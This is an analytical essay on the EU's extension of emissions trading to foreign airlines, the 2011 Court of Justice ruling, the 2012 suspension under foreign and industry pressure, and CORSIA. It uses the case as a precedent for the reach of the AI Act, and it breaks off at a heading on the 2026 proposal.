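# The EU's carbon charge on foreign airlines, its suspension, and what the case says about the reach of the AI Act

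## What the EU required of airlines, and whether the rule was extraterritorial

In 2008 the European Union decided that, from 2012, every airline flying to or from its airports would need carbon permits for the whole of each flight, including the parts over other countries and the open ocean. American airlines challenged the rule and lost in the EU's highest court in December 2011. In November 2012, under pressure from the United States, China, India and others, the EU suspended the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Owens Thomsen (2026), in *Europe and the ETS*, an article for the airlines' trade body IATA, ranks the quarrel "among the most contentious disputes in international aviation". The case is relevant to AI because the EU's AI Act of 2024 also binds foreign companies that serve the European market, and the suspension is a precedent for other governments making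 the EU back down on such a rule.

EU rules are usually expected to spread abroad through markets, which is known as the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when firms apply EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper to run than several, and de jure when other states copy the rules into their own law.

### Cap and trade, and the gap in the Kyoto Protocol

The rule extended the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a cap-and-trade system that began in 2005 and covered energy and industry. The authorities cap total emissions and issue a matching number of allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). After the end of each year, every emitter hands in one allowance per tonne emitted. Factories that can cut emissions for less than the market price of an allowance will do so and sell their spare allowances to factories whose cuts would cost more. Trading therefore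 determines which emitters make the cuts, without changing the total set by the cap.

The EU's emissions trading scheme did not cover aircraft at first. UN climate rules count almost all emissions against the country where they occur, which does not work for a flight that spends hours over the ocean. *Aviation and the European Union's Emission Trading Scheme* (Leggett, Elias and Shedd, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the obvious alternative of counting the emissions against the country that sold the fuel. Small countries with large fuel sales, such as the Netherlands, Malta and Singapore, objected because they had little influence over what foreign carriers flew, and carriers could refuel wherever no limit applied. So the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, left the problem open. Under its Article 2(2), those countries were to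 pursue cuts in aviation emissions through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation.

The EU had given ICAO until 2002 to act. In 2004 ICAO's environment committee found a global emissions trading scheme for aviation, built on a new legal instrument, too unattractive to pursue. The ICAO Assembly instead endorsed the option of states including international flights in their own schemes. In 2007 the Assembly urged states to cover other countries' airlines only by mutual agreement. The EU's members and fifteen other European states entered a formal reservation to this.

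EU legislators cited the 2004 resolution as support for the rule they then adopted. Nancy Young, of the trade association Airlines for America, told the US Senate that this was inaccurate because the same Assembly also asked states to refrain from unilateral environmental measures that would harm aviation (Young, 2012, *The European Union's Emissions Trading System*).

### What the directive required

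*Directive 2008/101/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) brought aviation into the EU ETS from 1 January 2012. It covered every flight arriving at or leaving an airport in the European Economic Area (EEA), meaning the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, whatever the airline's nationality, and it counted the fuel burned over the whole flight. This account calls these rules "full scope". The directive exempted military flights, aircraft under 5,700 kg, flights carrying foreign heads of state on official business, and commercial airlines with very few European flights or less than 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year. More than 4,000 operators remained, according to *The End of Market Power Europe* (De Ville, 2013), and each answered to a single EU state.

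The cap for 2012 was 97% of the average annual emissions from these flights in 2004–2006, and from 2013 it was 95%. For 2012, airlines would receive 85% of the allowances free and governments would auction the other 15%. From 2013 the free share would fall to 82%, and the 3% taken from it would go into a reserve for new airlines and for those growing by more than 18% a year. The free allowances therefore equalled about 82% of average 2004–2006 emissions for 2012 (0.85 × 0.97) and about 78% from 2013 (0.82 × 0.95).

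Each airline's slice of the pool depended on the traffic it had carried in 2010:

*free allowances = the airline's tonne-kilometres × (free pool ÷ all applicants' tonne-kilometres)*

A tonne-kilometre is one tonne of passengers, freight or mail carried one kilometre. Two airlines that moved the same load the same distance therefore got the same number of allowances, even if one burned a third more fuel.

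An airline that ran short of allowances could buy more at auction, from other airlines, or from the power stations and factories in the wider EU ETS. In 2012 it could also cover up to 15% of its obligation with credits from emission-cutting projects under the Kyoto Protocol. Airlines could therefore emit more than the aviation cap as long as they paid someone else to emit less.

An airline that failed to hand in enough allowances owed a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, and it still had to hand in the missing allowances the following year. Governments would publish its name. As a last resort, they could ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ban the airline from operating in the EU.

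Under Article 25a, the Commission could exempt flights arriving from a country that adopted its own measures to reduce the climate impact of its flights to Europe. According to the preamble, those measures had to have an environmental effect "at least equivalent" to that of the EU's, and the Commission decided whether they did. The exemption covered only arriving flights, so return flights stayed in the scheme unless there was a wider agreement. The preamble also expressed the hope that the scheme might serve as a model for emissions trading worldwide, which made the de jure Brussels effect a stated aim.

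### The bill for one flight

Young gave the Senate the emissions of a real flight from San Francisco to London in June 2011, broken down by where the aircraft was. The right-hand column below assumes that the flight emitted 200 tonnes of CO2, a round figure equivalent to burning about 63 tonnes of jet fuel.

| Where the emissions occurred | Share | Tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| US airspace and the ground at San Francisco | 29% | 58 |
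| Canadian airspace | 37% | 74 |
| High seas | 25% | 50 |
| EU airspace | just under 9% | about 18 |

Under full scope, the airline owes 200 allowances. That is about eleven times the 18 or so it would owe if the EU counted only emissions in its own airspace.

If the airline's free allocation, spread over its flights, covered 80% of this flight's emissions, the airline would have to buy 40 allowances. At €8 each, roughly the market price in 2012, they would cost €320, or €1.28 for each of 250 passengers. With no free allocation, the allowances would cost €1,600, or €6.40 per passenger. Refusing to take part would cost more, because the airline would owe €4,000 in penalties as well as the 40 allowances.

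Estimates of the cost to whole fleets varied with the interests of those quoting them. Young put the cost to US airlines, operators and consumers at $3.1 billion up to 2020. *EU Emissions Trading Scheme and the Court of Justice* (2012) records the same figure as the Americans' claim of lost revenue. De Ville reports forecasts that all airlines together would pay €1 billion to €1.4 billion in 2012 and perhaps €7 billion in 2020, and cites a study by Malina and colleagues in which US airlines gained €2 billion. Airlines can gain by raising fares by the market value of every allowance they use, including those they received free. De Ville suspects that governments objected to the principle more than to the cost. Young likewise told the senators that the dispute was "not really about the amount" and that the issue was jurisdiction.

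### Two kinds of reach

Critics called the scheme extraterritorial, but that word is used for two different kinds of rule. An extraterritorial rule in the strict sense governs conduct abroad without a sufficient link to the territory of the state that makes it. A demand that airlines surrender allowances for flights between San Francisco and Tokyo would have been an example. The legal scholar Joanne Scott uses the term "territorial extension" for a rule that applies only to those present in the territory, but whose requirements depend partly on what they do elsewhere. The aviation rule was of this second kind, because an airline incurred the duty by landing at an airport such as Heathrow, and the number of allowances it owed depended partly on the fuel it had burned over places such as Canada.

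Scott (2019), in *The global reach of EU law*, lists both, along with the Brussels effect, as ways EU law operates beyond the EU's borders. Under the Brussels effect, unlike the other two, the EU imposes no legal duty on conduct abroad. A manufacturer that sells the EU version of its product in Brazil does so because it suits the manufacturer. An American airline could avoid the EU's rule on the Canadian part of its route only by giving up the route.

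Even as a territorial extension, the aviation rule is lawful only if a landing is enough of a link to justify counting the nine or ten hours of flight before it. That question became the central dispute in court.

### The airlines go to court

The Air Transport Association of America (now Airlines for America), American, Continental and United sued the British government, which administered the airlines' obligations, in December 2009. National courts cannot strike down EU legislation, so the High Court in London referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011) upheld the directive on 21 December 2011, eleven days before the obligations began.

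The Court would test the directive against a treaty only if the treaty bound the EU, if it was of a kind that courts can apply, and if the provision in question was precise and unconditional. Part of the airlines' case rested on Article 2(2) of the Kyoto Protocol, which they read as reserving aviation emissions to ICAO. The Court found that the provision did not meet the third condition, so private parties could not rely on it. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had addressed the substance of the argument in her October opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011) and rejected it. She reasoned that the drafters could have written "only" through ICAO but did not, and that the EU had no duty to wait indefinitely for ICAO to act.

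### The Chicago Convention

The most natural basis for the airlines' challenge was the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international aviation, which had 190 member states at the time of the dispute. The airlines said the scheme broke three of its articles. Article 1 gives each state exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. Article 11 applies a state's air regulations to foreign aircraft entering, leaving or flying within its territory. Article 15 forbids charges levied solely for the right to enter or leave a state's territory.

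The Court of Justice did not decide whether the directive complied with the Chicago Convention. Every EU state belongs to the convention, but the EU does not. The Court held that the EU would be bound only if it had taken over all the powers its members had previously exercised in the field the convention covers. The members had kept some, including the powers to award traffic rights and set airport charges, so the convention could not be used to challenge the directive.

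Kokott agreed that the EU was not bound, but she still examined the articles and found no conflict. The scheme required compliance on arrival and departure, which Article 11 allows, and prescribed no route, speed or fuel limit over foreign soil. She read Article 15 mainly as a ban on discrimination by nationality.

DeJong (2012) maintains that extending the scheme conflicts with international air law, despite the Court's ruling. The judgment's reasoning leaves ample room for that view. The Court rejected the airlines' claim under the convention, the treaty that mattered most to other countries, because it found that the EU was not bound by that treaty. It therefore never decided whether the scheme breached the convention. The governments that would collect the allowances and impose the fines were all parties to the convention and were still bound by it.

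### Sovereignty over airspace and the high seas

Customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from settled state practice, binds the EU. The Court accepted three of the customary principles the airlines invoked: states are sovereign over their own airspace, no state may claim the high seas, and everyone may fly over them. It rejected a fourth, that only the country of registration has jurisdiction over an aircraft above the high seas, because the evidence for such a rule concerned ships. Kokott would have barred the airlines from relying on any of these principles, since they govern relations between states. The Court allowed the airlines to rely on the three it had accepted, but limited its review to "manifest error" by the legislature because custom is less precise than a treaty text.

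The Court found that the rule was not extraterritorial. An aircraft on the ground at an EU airport is under the full jurisdiction of that member state and of the EU. An aircraft is not subject to the scheme while it is over the Atlantic, and one that crosses European airspace without landing may never be. The duty falls on operators that have chosen to fly a route to or from an EU airport. The Court also accepted counting emissions from the whole flight. It held that the EU may require operators to meet its environmental criteria as a condition of doing business on its territory, and that EU law still applies when pollution reaching Europe comes from events partly outside it.

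Kokott offered three analogies: many countries tax worldwide income, competition authorities act against cartels formed abroad, and the Court had once allowed the confiscation of fish caught on the high seas when the vessel reached an EU port. None of them fits very well. A country that taxes worldwide income usually does so because the taxpayer lives there, which is a much stronger link than a landing. The fish were physically in the port, but the CO2 a plane emits over Canada does not arrive with it at Heathrow. Her better argument was that greenhouse gases warm the climate everywhere, including Europe, wherever they are emitted. But that is true of all emissions, so it cannot show where EU jurisdiction ends, which leaves only the landing to mark the limit.

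Scholars have questioned this point. *The European Union experience of extraterritoriality* finds a gap between the EU's professed respect for the limits of jurisdiction and its practice, which the EU justifies mostly by reading the territorial principle broadly. Young warned that if landing in the EU is enough to justify the charge, the EU could also tax the emissions from producing every American car or medicine it imports. Kokott also conceded that two countries with identical schemes would each count the whole flight. The airline would then owe 200 allowances at each end of the San Francisco flight. She replied that customary law allows this, as it allows double taxation. When the EU later turned to ships, Dobson and Ryngaert were still asking, in *Provocative Climate Protection*, whether international law gives it jurisdiction over emissions outside its territory.

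On balance, the Court was right that the rule did not simply claim to regulate foreign airspace. But its finding on customary international law is narrower than supporters of the scheme tended to suggest. The Court reviewed the rule only for manifest error, so a tribunal able to review it more fully might disagree.

### The Open Skies Agreement

The EU was itself a party to the 2007 Open Skies Agreement, which opened the transatlantic market to European and American airlines, so the Court had to address the substance of the airlines' argument under that agreement. Article 7 repeats the Chicago Convention's wording almost exactly, saying that each side's laws on the admission, departure and operation of aircraft apply when aircraft enter, leave or are within its territory. The airlines concluded that those laws apply nowhere else. The Court replied that the scheme was a law on admission and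 departure, because it applied to flights using EU airports, and that Article 7 therefore required American aircraft to comply.

The Court's reasoning comes close to assuming the answer. The parties were arguing about whether a charge measured by fuel burned over Canada "relates to" departure from London, and the Court settled the question by pointing to what triggered the charge, without addressing how it was measured.

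The airlines had a weaker argument under the environmental clause, Article 15(3), which requires each side to follow ICAO's environmental standards and to treat both sides' airlines fairly. Nobody had shown the Court a standard that the scheme breached, and Kokott classed ICAO's 2007 call for mutual agreement as a non-binding political declaration. The agreement forbids either side to limit the volume of traffic unilaterally, except for environmental reasons, but the scheme set no limit on flights or on an aircraft's emissions. The scheme also applied to all airlines alike, and Kokott added that exempting foreign carriers would have given them an advantage over their European competitors.

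### Was it a tax on fuel?

The remaining complaint, in Switzer's summary, was that the scheme taxed fuel consumption. Article 11 of the Open Skies Agreement exempts aircraft fuel from taxes, duties, fees and charges unless they reflect the cost of a service. The airlines had a precedent in *Braathens*, a 1999 case in which the same Court treated a Swedish environmental tax on domestic flights as a tax on fuel.

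The Court answered that a tax has a base and a rate fixed in advance, and that the money goes to the state. Under the EU ETS, nobody could know beforehand what the scheme would cost an airline per tonne of fuel, because that depended on the airline's free allocation and the market price of allowances. An efficient airline might even sell spare allowances at a profit. There was therefore no "direct and inseverable link" between the fuel and the financial burden. Auctioning 15% of the allowances did not change this. Kokott had found it "unusual, to put it mildly" to call a price set by supply and demand a tax.

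This is the least convincing part of the judgment as economics, because for an airline deciding how much fuel to burn, the scheme works like a fuel tax whose rate moves with the allowance price. Under the directive, an airline's emissions are its fuel use multiplied by a fixed factor, about 3.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of jet fuel. At €8 an allowance, burning one more tonne of fuel therefore costs the airline about €25. It bears that cost even if it uses a free allowance, because it could have sold the allowance instead.

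The legal test also changed. *Braathens* relied on the link between the fuel and the pollutants, which for CO2 could hardly be closer. In 2011 the Court looked instead for a link between the fuel and the money. It distinguished the Swedish levy because that was paid entirely to the state, and Kokott distinguished the case because it concerned the EU's internal market rules, which the Open Skies Agreement does not share. Those are respectable legal grounds, but they rest on the form of the payment, and an American negotiator who had signed a clause to keep fuel free of charges could fairly feel that the EU had found a way round it.

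### The limits of a ruling from Luxembourg

The judgment settled that the directive was valid in EU law, and every court in the EU had to accept it. It did not bind the governments of the United States, China or India, which had not been parties to the case. The Open Skies Agreement provides for arbitration between its signatories, so the United States did not have to accept the Court's reading of Article 7. The Court had declined to apply the Chicago Convention, but other governments could still invoke it against the EU's member states. The judges also could not stop a foreign legislature from forbidding its own airlines to comply, as the US House of Representatives had already voted to do in October 2011, according to Leggett and colleagues. An airline subject to both laws would have to hand in allowances in Europe and would break the law at home by doing so.

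## How foreign governments made the EU suspend the rule

The EU suspended the rule in November 2012, before any airline had to pay. Airlines had until 30 April 2013 to hand in their first allowances, for flights made during 2012. The suspension became known as "stop the clock", the phrase that the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, used for it. By November 2012, opposing governments had issued joint declarations, told airlines not to comply and held up orders for European aircraft. The US Congress had only one more vote to hold before passing a blocking law, which forbids a country's own firms to comply with a foreign rule or lets the government forbid it.

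### Declarations in Delhi and Moscow

*The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* (Vihma and van Asselt, 2014) traces the start of the campaign to 27 September 2011, when China and Russia said in a statement that the rule violated other states' sovereignty. Three days later, 21 governments, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and Brazil, signed a declaration in Delhi urging the EU to change the rule's geographical scope and to work through ICAO. Haßlinger's sources suggested that the US Federal Aviation Administration had drafted the text (*Climate Conundrums at High Altitude*, 2014). ICAO's governing council then adopted a decision based on the declaration, despite a formal reservation by its European members.

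The signatories shared an objection about sovereignty but differed in their other grievances. Developing countries wanted the EU to apply the principle in the UN climate treaties that rich countries should do more than poor ones. The EU's rule treated all airlines alike, as the Chicago Convention's ban on discrimination requires. The United States and other rich countries opposed special treatment for developing countries, so the EU could not have satisfied the whole coalition by amending that part of the rule.

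The group met again in Moscow on 22 February 2012 and listed possible countermeasures. Governments could forbid their airlines to take part, bring a formal dispute under the Chicago Convention or at the World Trade Organization, reopen air service agreements, refuse new routes to European airlines, or impose charges on them. The group did not agree to act together, according to *Moscow effort to coordinate resistance to European climate law fizzles* by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that supported the EU's rule. The declarations had little visible effect in Brussels. On 9 March all 27 member states backed the Commission, as Agence Europe reported in *Aviation ETS, trade war* (2012).

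### Orders not to comply

China went beyond declarations in early February 2012, when it forbade its airlines to take part in the scheme without government approval. Vihma and van Asselt, like Haßlinger, report that India gave its airlines a similar order, but the GMF (2012), a transatlantic think tank, wrote in an October policy brief that India was still considering one.

Haßlinger reports that eight Chinese and two Indian airlines failed to meet the scheme's administrative requirements. The other airlines, including the American ones, complied but kept protesting. The ten were among more than 4,000 operators, but ignoring them would have invited others to follow. The EU would have had to fine them and perhaps eventually ban them from its airports. China threatened to impound European aircraft if the EU punished Chinese airlines, according to Eco-Business's *Airbus ministers seek suspension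 of EU emissions plan*.

Individual member states were responsible for imposing those fines. A Reuters investigation (2012), published a month after the suspension, found that some governments realised only late that their own agencies, not the Commission, would have to collect from hostile foreign airlines. A government that had voted for the rule in 2008 now faced a direct confrontation with Beijing over it.

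### The Airbus orders

China also had leverage as a customer, since it was buying more than one in five of the aircraft produced by the European manufacturer Airbus. In early 2012 Airbus said that China was holding back approval for orders worth $12 billion, which roughly matches De Ville's figure of €9.6 billion. Accounts of the number of planes range from 45 to 55. Airbus warned that the delay endangered 2,000 jobs at the company and its suppliers, and postponed part of a planned increase in production.

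It is less clear how far the Chinese government directed this. China's aviation chief said the government would not dictate what airlines bought, but a Chinese ambassador told the press that the government's view of the EU scheme had influenced the decision on 35 long-haul A330s. Haßlinger suspects that another ten planes, ordered by Hong Kong Airlines, were in doubt because the airline had expanded too fast. China also signed for 50 Airbus planes worth more than $4 billion during a visit by the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in August 2012, so it was not boycotting Airbus outright. But a manufacturer plans its parts and staff long before delivery, so Airbus lost money and certainty even when China only delayed orders.

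After the suspension, China released the orders gradually. China Eastern announced a purchase of 60 Airbus planes within a month. In April 2013, during a visit by the French president, François Hollande, Beijing approved 18 of 45 blocked A330s and held back the rest pending the outcome of talks at ICAO, according to *Airbus to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fox Business. France and Germany therefore still had orders to lose when the EU decided what should follow the suspension.

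### The American law

Airlines for America lobbied for more than two years to win over Congress and the Obama administration. The House of Representatives had passed its bill in October 2011, and in September 2012 the Senate passed a somewhat different one, which the House still had to approve. Some later accounts treat the resulting law as a cause of the suspension, so the order of events matters:

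| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | The Senate passes its bill |
| October | Hollande raises his concerns with the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso |
| 9 November | ICAO's council meets and, in the EU's view, makes progress on a global measure |
| 12 November | Hedegaard announces the suspension |
| 13 November | The House passes the Senate's bill |
| 20 November | The Commission publishes the legal proposal for the suspension |
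| 27 November | President Obama signs the bill |

The EU announced the suspension 15 days before the US ban was signed into law, but the prospect of the ban could have prompted the announcement, because both chambers had already voted for a ban in some form and its passage was easy to foresee. A source told Reuters that Barroso wanted to move before the Americans finished "so as not to be seen to be pushed". Several members mentioned the announcement in the House debate the day after it was made, which is printed in the Congressional Record (2012). John Mica, who had written the House's earlier bill, suggested that the pending legislation might be the reason for the announcement. Henry Waxman, who opposed the bill, argued that the announcement had made it unnecessary.

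The law was also milder than its title, the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (U.S. Congress, 2012). The transportation secretary had to bar American airlines from taking part only if the secretary found that a ban served the public interest, after weighing the effects on consumers, airlines, energy security and foreign relations. The secretary also had to hold a public hearing at least 30 days before any ban, and reconsider the question whenever the EU amended its directive.

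Officials also had to take steps to hold American operators "harmless" from the scheme. Waxman warned that airlines barred from complying would incur more than $20 billion in European penalties by 2020. The law kept the government from paying these penalties out of the transportation department's budget or the federal aviation fund. Waxman thought the government might instead have to charge European airlines and pass the money to American ones, which could start a trade war.

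### How the pressure worked inside the EU

European airlines mostly accepted the scheme, because it covered their foreign competitors too, until other governments began to make it harder for them to do business. China was slow to grant landing permits. Russia refused visas to crews and denied Finnair new flight permits, although Russia and EU states had quarrelled over flights across Siberia long before. Haßlinger reports that when European airlines complained to the authorities in China and India, officials told them to lobby their own governments.

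On 12 March 2012, Airbus, six airlines and two engine makers wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, the four countries where Airbus builds its planes. The member states had unanimously backed the Commission three days earlier, but the companies asked for a compromise before the "punitive trade measures" got worse. Ten days after the letter, the French prime minister, François Fillon, urged Commission President Barroso to find a solution. By September, ministers from the Airbus countries were openly seeking a suspension. Britain also worried about London's position as a hub for transatlantic flights.

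Hedegaard had argued that giving way to threats would send an "extremely unfortunate signal". She preferred to use the directive's exemption for countries with comparable measures of their own, which she offered to India in March. According to anonymous sources cited by Reuters, Britain, France and Germany eventually wanted to take aviation out of the EU ETS altogether, while Hedegaard, with Barroso's support, held out for a one-year freeze after which the original rule would return automatically. Hedegaard declined to discuss lobbying and said that all three governments supported the freeze. They may well have supported it once they could not get aviation removed.

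Four days after the announcement, Fabrice Brégier, the head of Airbus, wrote to China's aviation chief that "through our joint efforts" they had protected Chinese airlines from the scheme. Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, concluded that EU governments had given China a veto over European policy. Brégier was asking China to release 45 planes, so he had good reason to exaggerate Airbus's role. Still, the letter confirms that the company lobbied for the outcome China wanted and expected to be rewarded for it.

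### From a one-year freeze to a four-year exemption

The Parliament and the member states adopted the suspension in April 2013, just before the first allowances fell due. Flights within the EEA stayed in the scheme, including those by foreign airlines. Hedegaard had promised that the scheme would return to its full scope if the ICAO Assembly failed to reach a global agreement that autumn.

The Assembly agreed to design a global market-based measure by 2016, to start in 2020. This formally met the EU's condition. It also voted 97 to 39 that states should not include other countries' airlines in an emissions trading scheme without mutual agreement. Vihma and van Asselt note that even small developing countries that the EU would have exempted opposed its position.

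On 16 October 2013 the Commission proposed to charge international flights only for the part flown in European airspace. An airline flying from San Francisco to London would then owe about 18 allowances instead of 200 for a flight that emits 200 tonnes. This answered the complaint about charging for emissions over Canada or the Atlantic. But Germany, Britain, France and Finland, among others, rejected the proposal in December and asked to keep exempting intercontinental flights entirely. They argued that going ahead would endanger the talks at ICAO. Vihma and van Asselt find this argument circular, because the EU had acted in the first place only after some 15 years without results at ICAO.

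Members of the European Parliament backed the airspace proposal in January 2014. They had a strong bargaining position because, as Transport & Environment pointed out in *EU governments dismantle emissions trading for international aviation*, full scope would have come back into force if the two sides failed to agree. But on 4 March the Parliament's negotiators accepted an exemption covering 2013 to 2016, which meant the airline flying from San Francisco owed nothing. The Parliament approved the exemption that spring.

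De Ville reports an estimate by Transport & Environment that the exemption cut covered emissions by three quarters compared with the original rule, and by a third compared with the airspace proposal. If both figures are right, the airspace proposal would have covered about three eighths of the original emissions, so the Commission had already proposed giving up most of the coverage before the member states rejected its plan. Vihma and van Asselt give a smaller cut of 60%, from 210 million tonnes to 84 million. Their 210 million is the original cap, and actual emissions may have been higher, which would explain part of the difference.

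The retreat also shifted the burden among European airlines. An earlier study that Haßlinger cites projected that a scheme limited to flights within the EU would cover 97.5% of the low-cost airline Ryanair's flights but only 28% of Lufthansa's. So low-cost and regional airlines wanted the scheme to cover all flights or none.

### Why the EU gave way

The scheme's cost does not explain much of the foreign opposition, because governments do not usually risk a trade war over a bill this small. The French economic institute OFCE estimated that, at the allowance price of early 2012, the scheme would add about €2 to the cost of a Paris to New York ticket. The forecast bill for all airlines in 2012 was between a seventh and a tenth of the value of the Airbus orders in dispute. Airlines could still reasonably fear that allowances would become more expensive and that other countries would add charges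 of their own.

The EU said it suspended the rule to give ICAO room. The Commission's memo on the day of the announcement, *Stopping the clock of ETS and aviation emissions* (European Commission, 2012), called the suspension a "gesture of good faith" after the ICAO council's meeting of 9 November. The EU had always said that it preferred a global scheme, and ICAO did agree the next year to design one. But this was probably not the main reason, because according to Haßlinger, some in the industry had known since the summer that the Commission was preparing a move and waiting for the right moment. Haßlinger concluded from interviews that pressure from ministers of the Airbus countries was the only real cause. "Only" is probably too strong, given the bill in Congress. More likely, the ICAO meeting gave the Commission an occasion for a decision it already had other reasons to take.

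De Ville attributes the retreat to the EU's declining market power. The EU's share of world imports fell from 19.5% in 1999 to 16% in 2012, so access to its market was worth less to others, and European industry had become less willing to support strict rules. The point about industry fits the evidence better. A slow fall in import share cannot explain why unanimous support in March turned into a suspension in November, and nearly all foreign airlines had filed their data, as one would expect if they needed access to the European market. The EU was vulnerable because it sold aircraft abroad, and the countries that sold them had a large say in its decisions.

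Vihma and van Asselt argue that the dispute was about power. Foreign governments feared that if the EU could charge for emissions from flights, it might next charge for those from shipping or from making imported goods. Large developing countries also disliked a rule that treated their companies like those of rich countries. And opponents expected the EU to become divided under pressure, as it had before. The hostile reception of the airspace proposal supports this account, because objections to charging for emissions outside Europe could not explain it. It is harder to test whether opponents expected the EU to give way, although Europe's behaviour in 2012 and 2013 can only have strengthened that expectation.

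Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", is more sceptical. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that foreign governments have "only an imperfect ability" to restrain the EU with sanctions, and that the greatest check on its rules comes from within the EU. There is good reason to doubt trade threats, since carrying them out also hurts the country that makes them. If China had stopped buying from Airbus, it would have depended on Boeing alone for large jets. The states that met in Moscow never agreed on joint sanctions, and the American law let a cabinet secretary decide whether to impose a ban.

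Yet these governments got what they wanted without fully carrying out their threats. China lost little by delaying a few dozen aircraft, but the delay alarmed France and Germany, which then pressed the Commission to back down. Bradford is right that the decisive resistance came from inside the EU, but foreign governments had deliberately provoked it.

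## The UN scheme that followed, and the EU's partial return in 2026

In 2014 the EU exempted intercontinental flights while ICAO worked on a global scheme. In October 2016 ICAO's Assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The EU can therefore argue that it traded its rule for a worldwide one rather than simply losing it. If so, the trade was a poor one, because CORSIA costs airlines a small fraction of what the EU ETS would. In July 2026 the Commission proposed restoring part of the charge on intercontinental flights.

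### How CORSIA works

Under CORSIA, airlines may emit as much as they like, but once the industry's total emissions exceed a baseline, they must buy offset credits for a share of their own. Each credit represents a tonne of CO2 that a project elsewhere, such as one protecting a forest, has avoided or removed.

Under ICAO's rules, states chose whether to join the scheme's pilot phase (2021–2023) and first phase (2024–2026). The second phase (2027–2035) is mandatory for states with a significant share of international air traffic, though most of the poorest countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt. A route counts only if the states at both ends take part. GreenAir News notes that China, India and Brazil have so far stayed out. A flight from Paris to Beijing has therefore needed no credits, whichever airline flew it.

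The baseline was originally the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft, which would have lowered that average sharply, so ICAO used 2019 alone for the pilot phase. In 2022 the Assembly set the baseline at 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024 onwards. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, a law firm's briefing, gives 2028 as the starting year, perhaps because airlines have until January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024–2026. Airlines owed nothing for the pilot phase because traffic had not fully recovered, so the first deadline for handing in credits under the global scheme falls more than 15 years after the EU suspended its own rule to allow for such a scheme.

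Until 2032, an airline's obligation for a year is:

*credits owed = the airline's emissions on covered routes × (all covered emissions − baseline) ÷ all covered emissions*

The fraction is the same for every airline, so one that has not grown still buys credits if its competitors have, and one that expands quickly pays only the average rate. From 2033, an airline's own growth will count for 15% of the calculation.

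### What one airline would pay under each scheme

Suppose an airline emits one million tonnes of CO2 a year on flights from EU airports to the Gulf. The Commission puts CORSIA's baseline at roughly 500 million tonnes. If covered emissions reach 625 million, 125 million tonnes, or 20% of the total, are above the baseline, so the airline owes credits for 20% of its own emissions, or 200,000 credits. Under the EU ETS it would owe one million allowances, one for every tonne. AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029* notes that existing law moved airlines to full auctioning from 2026, so none of those allowances would be free.

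The table assumes prices of €15 for a credit and €75 for an allowance. These are round figures for illustration, not market quotations.

| Scheme | What the airline hands in | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| CORSIA only | 200,000 credits | €3 million |
| EU ETS only | 1,000,000 allowances | €75 million |
| Both, with CORSIA costs deducted | 200,000 credits and 960,000 allowances | €75 million |

On these assumptions, the EU ETS costs 25 times as much as CORSIA. If the credit price and the fraction both doubled, CORSIA would still cost only €12 million. The incentive to save fuel differs just as much, because burning one more tonne of jet fuel costs the airline about €9 under CORSIA and about €236 under the EU ETS.

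The last row shows the deduction the Commission proposed in 2026. The airline spends €3 million on credits, which is the price of 40,000 allowances, so it hands in 40,000 fewer. It avoids paying twice, but still pays as much in total as it would under the EU scheme alone.

### Did European pressure produce CORSIA?

The timing suggests that EU pressure helped bring about the UN scheme. ICAO had achieved little in some 15 years, but within a year of the EU's suspension it agreed to design a global measure. It adopted CORSIA less than three months before the EU's exemption was due to expire at the end of 2016. Without an agreement, other governments would have faced the original rule again. ICAO credits the EU and its member states with an "instrumental role" in building consensus, though in a statement urging the EU not to depart from the agreement.

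Airlines also had their own reason to want a UN scheme. They and most governments support CORSIA because a patchwork of national and regional schemes would raise costs, according to *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026). But the EU ETS was the main such scheme, so this motive also owed much to the EU's actions.

European pressure had much less influence on what the scheme required. By 2014 other governments had seen the EU retreat twice, and they could expect it to accept a modest scheme. CORSIA charges only for growth above the baseline and doesn't cover many routes. Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, a campaign group cited by Euronews (2026), estimates that it covers about 60% of international aviation's CO2. In a technical assessment cited by the Commission, ICAO itself expects emissions to keep growing above the baseline because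 not all states take part.

The EU probably got a global scheme sooner than it would have by waiting, but it did not get other countries to adopt emissions trading for aviation, which was the hope expressed in the 2008 directive.

### Two more extensions and a test

In 2017 the EU extended the exemption to the end of 2023, rather than making it permanent, to see how CORSIA would turn out. In 2023 it extended the exemption again, to 31 December 2026, so a freeze first set for one year was due to last fourteen. The EU ETS now covers departures to Britain and Switzerland as well as flights within the EEA.

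The 2023 law required the Commission to report by 1 July 2026 on whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough to match the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and whether the participating states accounted for at least 70% of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA fell short, the Commission had to propose extending the EU ETS to flights leaving the EEA, "as appropriate". Such a proposal would reopen the dispute, but the qualifier left the Commission room to decide how far to go.

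Lobbying began well before the deadline. In April 2026 a group of campaigners and companies asked for the EU ETS to cover all departing flights, noting that it still left out most of European aviation's emissions (*Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension*, 2026). Another group, in a letter quoted by Euronews, wanted a strengthened CORSIA as the single global framework.

### The proposal of 17 July 2026

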